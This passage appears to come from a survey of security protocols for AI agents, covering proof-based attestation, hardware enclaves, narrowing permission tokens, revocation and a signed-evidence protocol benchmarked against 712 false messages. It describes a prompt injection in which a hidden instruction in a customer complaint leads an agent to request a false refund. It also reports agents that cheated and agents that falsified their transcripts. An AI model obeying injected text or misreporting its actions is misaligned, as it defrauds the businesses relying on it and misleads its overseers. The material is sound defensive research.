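*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a signature shows only who holds a key. A thief with the planning agent's key could run a different program and sign its output. Lin and colleagues therefore use a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a proof that this exact program turned the given inputs into the given output. Anyone can check the proof without running the program again or seeing its private inputs.

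The agent's owner first publishes a fingerprint of the program, a hash of its configuration and the owner's identifier on a blockchain. The agent then builds up its evidence in stages:

1. **Owner.** A camera photographs the person operating the agent, and a neural network turns the face into 128 numbers. The agent proves that these are close enough to the owner's stored numbers, without revealing either set.
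2. **Configuration.** The agent proves that its local configuration matches the hash on the blockchain.
3. **Each turn of the conversation.** The agent proves that a language model's reply came from a particular server over a valid TLS connection, and that the registered program processed the reply correctly.

Each proof includes a check of the one before it, so nobody can omit or reorder a step. The partner checks the last proof and an owner-signed credential that lists what the agent may do.

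On an Apple M1 computer, the prototype took 15 seconds to prove the owner check, 31 seconds for the configuration and about 40 seconds for each turn. A three-turn conversation would need more than two and a half minutes of proving. Checking a proof took 14 to 93 milliseconds. Each stage added about 250 kilobytes to the proof in these measurements, although Lin and colleagues predict in an appendix that proofs will stay the same size as conversations get longer.

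This design assumes a stronger attacker than InterSAGE does, one who may hold the agent's private keys, control the machine it runs on and forge replies from outside services. Lin and colleagues argue briefly that each attack would fail, using induction for the chain of proofs, but they give no formal model of the whole protocol and report no attack tests. The proof of the owner check begins with the 128 numbers, so the design has to trust the camera and the neural network even though the attacker may control the machine. The published steps also don't include a nonce from the partner, so on a plain reading the final proof shows what ran but not how recently.

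### Why known code does not settle behavior

In Binding Agent ID, the language model runs on someone else's server, outside the proof. Suppose a customer's complaint contains hidden instructions. The registered program passes the complaint to the model, the model returns a request for a false refund, and the program processes that request as its code specifies, so every proof is valid. Checking the operator's identity can exclude only commands from an unauthorized operator, not instructions hidden in a complaint, although Lin and colleagues say that the check prevents command injection.

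Moving the model inside the attested boundary would not solve this problem. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys the use of trusted execution environments for agents. These are hardware features that isolate a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the cloud company's software. The hardware can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running, so a remote partner can check the program before sending it secrets.

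Hostile text can redirect a language model without altering any of the code that the hardware measures. Forough and colleagues explain that attestation can identify the code and the model, but cannot establish that:

- the agent's goals are the ones its user intended;
- an attested partner or tool is telling the truth;
- nobody tampered with the model's weights before the hardware measured them; or
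- a request still means what the user meant after several agents have passed it on.

Vaid's cheating experiments illustrate the problem, since attestation could not have told the agents that cheated from those that did not.

Hardware protection is more useful against a dishonest cloud company, which could otherwise read an agent's keys and conversations from memory. In strand-space terms, it supports the assumption that the agent's private key is outside $K_P$. The protocol around it must still be sound. Forough and colleagues compared seven systems, and none fully ensured that evidence was recent and not a replay. They also found no established framework that protects an agent system from end to end.

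### Permissions that can only shrink

Developers can limit what a language model is able to do even if nobody can predict how it will respond to hostile text. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A planning agent that passes such a token to a bookkeeping agent gives it every permission the token carries, and a thief who copies the token gets the same permissions. A narrowing token lets an agent pass on only permissions it already has. A holder-bound token works only for an agent that can also prove its identity, usually with a private key.

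Dantuluri and Sundi describe several existing standards and token formats. OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693) issues a new token at each delegation and records the chain. RFC 8705 and RFC 9449 bind a token to its holder. Macaroons and Biscuit are token formats that let any holder add restrictions but not remove them. They argue that no standard yet combines narrower permissions, tokens bound to their holders, short lifetimes and checks outside the model at every step of a delegation between agents. Their company sells such a product, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

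The researchers built a small broker that combines these features and attacked it themselves. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent with a bearer token could take all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment. With the broker, it could take only the actions its task required, 1.5 on average. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens and resisted 11 attacks on its design. These tests show that the broker did what its designers intended, but they are not a security proof. A stolen token still worked if the thief could also present the victim's identity, so the protection gained by binding a token to its holder depends on how well the system authenticates that holder.

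*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) gives a written proof of narrowing for Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol that covers both permissions and factual claims. Each chain of permissions begins with a named person. For example, Alice might approve a grant that lets the planning agent request refunds of up to 200 dollars on order 81 for the next hour. If the grant permits delegation, the planning agent can ask for a child grant of up to 150 dollars for a bookkeeping agent. A separate service, the signer, checks each new grant before signing it, and the payments agent checks the whole chain again.

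Let $C_i$ be the restrictions in grant $i$, with Alice's grant as number 0, and let $\mathrm{Sat}(C_i)$ be the set of requests that satisfy them. Ghosh proves that, for any request $a$ whose chain of $n$ delegations passes the checks,

$$a \in \mathrm{Sat}(C_n) \subseteq \cdots \subseteq \mathrm{Sat}(C_0)$$

The proof uses a fixed table that lists when one restriction implies another. For example, "at most 150" implies "at most 200". Every restriction in a parent grant must follow from one in the child grant, so the child can't permit anything the parent forbids. The table is deliberately incomplete. "At least 81" and "at most 81" together allow only 81, but the table has no rule that lets them replace "equals 81". Leaving out such rules loses some flexibility but makes it easier for different programs to reach the same answer.

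The attacker in this proof controls the sending agent completely, so the proof covers insider agents. The proof relies on the signer to issue Alice's grant only if she approved those exact terms. If the signer mistakenly signs a child that is too broad, the payments agent's own check catches the mistake. Unlike A2A, the chain also lets the payments agent see who first gave permission and which agents passed it on.

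Withdrawing permission is harder than narrowing it. Proof-Carrying Messages has no way to revoke a grant, so the signer limits the first grant in each chain to 24 hours. InterSAGE can revoke an agent's card, which also cancels the cards of every agent below it in the delegation chain.

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows why a system that supports revocation must record more than who currently has access. Suppose a company authorizes a manager agent, which authorizes an export agent. In a second case, the company also authorizes the export agent directly. Both agents have access in both cases. If the company revokes the manager's permission, the export agent loses access in the first case but keeps it in the second.

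Choi and colleagues prove that the number of such hidden differences grows very quickly. Suppose $N$ agents form a chain that starts with the company, and each participant authorizes the next. Any of $N(N-1)/2$ extra grants can skip ahead in the chain without changing who can reach whom. Each one matters later, because revoking all the other grants to its recipient reveals whether it exists. Ten agents allow 45 extra grants, so $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion, histories look the same now but can require different decisions later. The system needs only 45 bits to record these possibilities exactly, but it has to keep the right facts. The result assumes that the system has already authenticated every participant and every change.

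Language models did badly when they had to make such decisions from short extracts of the history. Choi and colleagues gave four open-weight models pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers. With extracts of at most 256 tokens, the models got both answers right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When they also received a trusted decision from outside, they got both right in 15 or 16 pairs. The extracts may have left out facts the models needed, but a company's own summaries could do the same. It seems safer to let ordinary software decide from a complete record.

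None of these limits stops a hijacked planning agent from making a false request within Alice's grant, such as a 150-dollar refund for goods that nobody returned.

### Claims with evidence from an outside log

An agent's own account of its actions is weak evidence. Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified their transcripts. Proof-Carrying Messages lets an agent support its claims with records that it could not have written:

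1. Before the agent uses a tool, it must ask the signer, which can allow the call, refuse it or ask a person to approve it. The signer records the decision in a log.
2. For important calls, a separate program runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If the agent runs the tool itself, the signer marks the result as the agent's own report.
3. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the records behind each claim, and the signer signs the whole message. The agent never holds a signing key.
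4. The receiver checks the signature and uses a short list of hashes to confirm that each record is in the log. It doesn't need to contact the signer.

The receiver marks a claim as proven if someone other than the agent wrote a record that establishes it. It marks a claim as unproven if there is no evidence, if the only evidence is the agent's own report, or if it cannot tell whether the record matches. It marks a claim as failed if the claim is malformed, its evidence does not pass verification, or no record supports it. The receiver rejects the message if any claim has failed. If none has failed but some are unproven, it should treat the unproven claims as the sender's word.

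Most of the difficulty is in matching records to claims. An agent chooses the names of its own tool calls, so it could give the name "refund-81-approved" to a harmless request to read a file and have Alice approve that request. An early draft of the protocol accepted the resulting record as proof that Alice had approved the refund. The current version also requires the records of both the approval request and the call that Alice was asked about. A person's approval of a $5 refund could also support a request for $50 until Ghosh added a check that the approval covers the current request.

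The protocol supports only four kinds of claim: a test command succeeded, a named person approved a call, the agent reached a particular internet host, or the agent wrote a particular file. None of them covers "the customer returned the goods". A warehouse worker could approve the refund and the payments agent could verify that approval, but the agent would still have to trust the worker about whether the goods came back.

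Ghosh gives written proofs that an accepted message came from the signer, that its evidence is genuine, and that an agent's own reports can never prove a claim. The attacker again controls the sending agent and can also record, replay and redirect messages. The proofs assume that the signer, the programs that report tool results and the people who approve calls are honest. They also assume sound cryptography and roughly synchronized clocks.

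The argument about origin resembles an unsolicited test, since only the signer could have made the signature. The receiver remembers the nonces it has seen and rejects messages whose timestamps differ from its own clock by more than a set limit, five minutes by default. It sends no nonce of its own. Ghosh proves that the receiver accepts each message at most once, even if it restarts, so replaying a recorded refund request cannot lead to a second payment.

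### How many false messages got through

To test the protocol, Ghosh generated 926 messages from real test runs, web requests, file changes and approvals. Of these, 712 were false. Some reported an invented event, while others contained altered evidence, replayed a message or exceeded a permission. Ghosh also built models of six deployed protocols from their specifications.

| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted, out of 712 |
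|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 |
| A2A with a signed Agent Card | 712 |
| Fetch.ai uAgents: the sender's signature and the intended recipient | 702 |
| RFC 9421: the sender's signature on a web request, with replay checks | 682 |
| Only the outside signer's signature from Proof-Carrying Messages | 643 |
| SCITT: whether the records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent: signed permission for a purchase | 509 |
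| AP2: signed permission for a purchase | 504 |
| All the checks in Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 |

The result for a plain signature depends on whose key signs the message. The row with 643 uses the outside signer's key, which a lying agent cannot use, so the check catches messages with forged or missing signatures. When agents sign with their own keys, as in uAgents and RFC 9421, a lying agent can put a valid signature on a false message. The checks in these two caught only some replayed messages.

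Proof-Carrying Messages rejected 626 of the false messages and marked another 76 as unproven. The 10 it accepted all used genuine but outdated evidence. In five, a test had passed but failed after someone changed the code. In the other five, the agent cited a version of a file that it had since overwritten. The protocol can prove that an event happened, but not that nothing has changed since. A receiver can reduce the risk by refusing old evidence. Ghosh has proposed a format that would include every later record from the same run.

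There are good reasons not to read the table as a ranking. Ghosh designed the protocol, chose the kinds of lie and built the benchmark, and added the six models only after seeing the first results. Many of the lies are also about things the other protocols do not try to check. For example, AP2 and Verifiable Intent deal with permission to buy something, while 450 of the false messages were about tests, hosts or files.

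The benchmark also helped shape the protocol. In the first version, Proof-Carrying Messages accepted 23 of 687 false messages, 13 of them for reasons other than outdated evidence. Ghosh fixed those flaws, added messages to test the fixes and ran the benchmark again. The final figure shows that the fixes worked, but it may understate how often the protocol would accept new kinds of false message.

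The protocol missed two of the four targets that Ghosh had set in advance. It accepted at least one false message, when the target was none, and it proved 76 of the 78 honest claims that had outside evidence (97.4%), when the target was at least 99%. The two unproven claims involved websites that the agent had reached but that returned an error. The protocol met the other two targets, as claims based only on the agent's own reports always remained unproven and two separately written verifiers agreed on every message. Checking a message took about a millisecond, but a sender had to wait about a second for the log to include its latest records.

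The whole design depends on the signer, because a single key signs the messages, the grants and the state of the log, and anyone who steals it can forge all three. Ghosh recommends running the signer under a different user account, on a different machine or under separate control from the agent. Between two companies, it also matters who runs the signer. If the shop runs it, the payments company is protected against the shop's agent being hijacked, but not against a dishonest shop.
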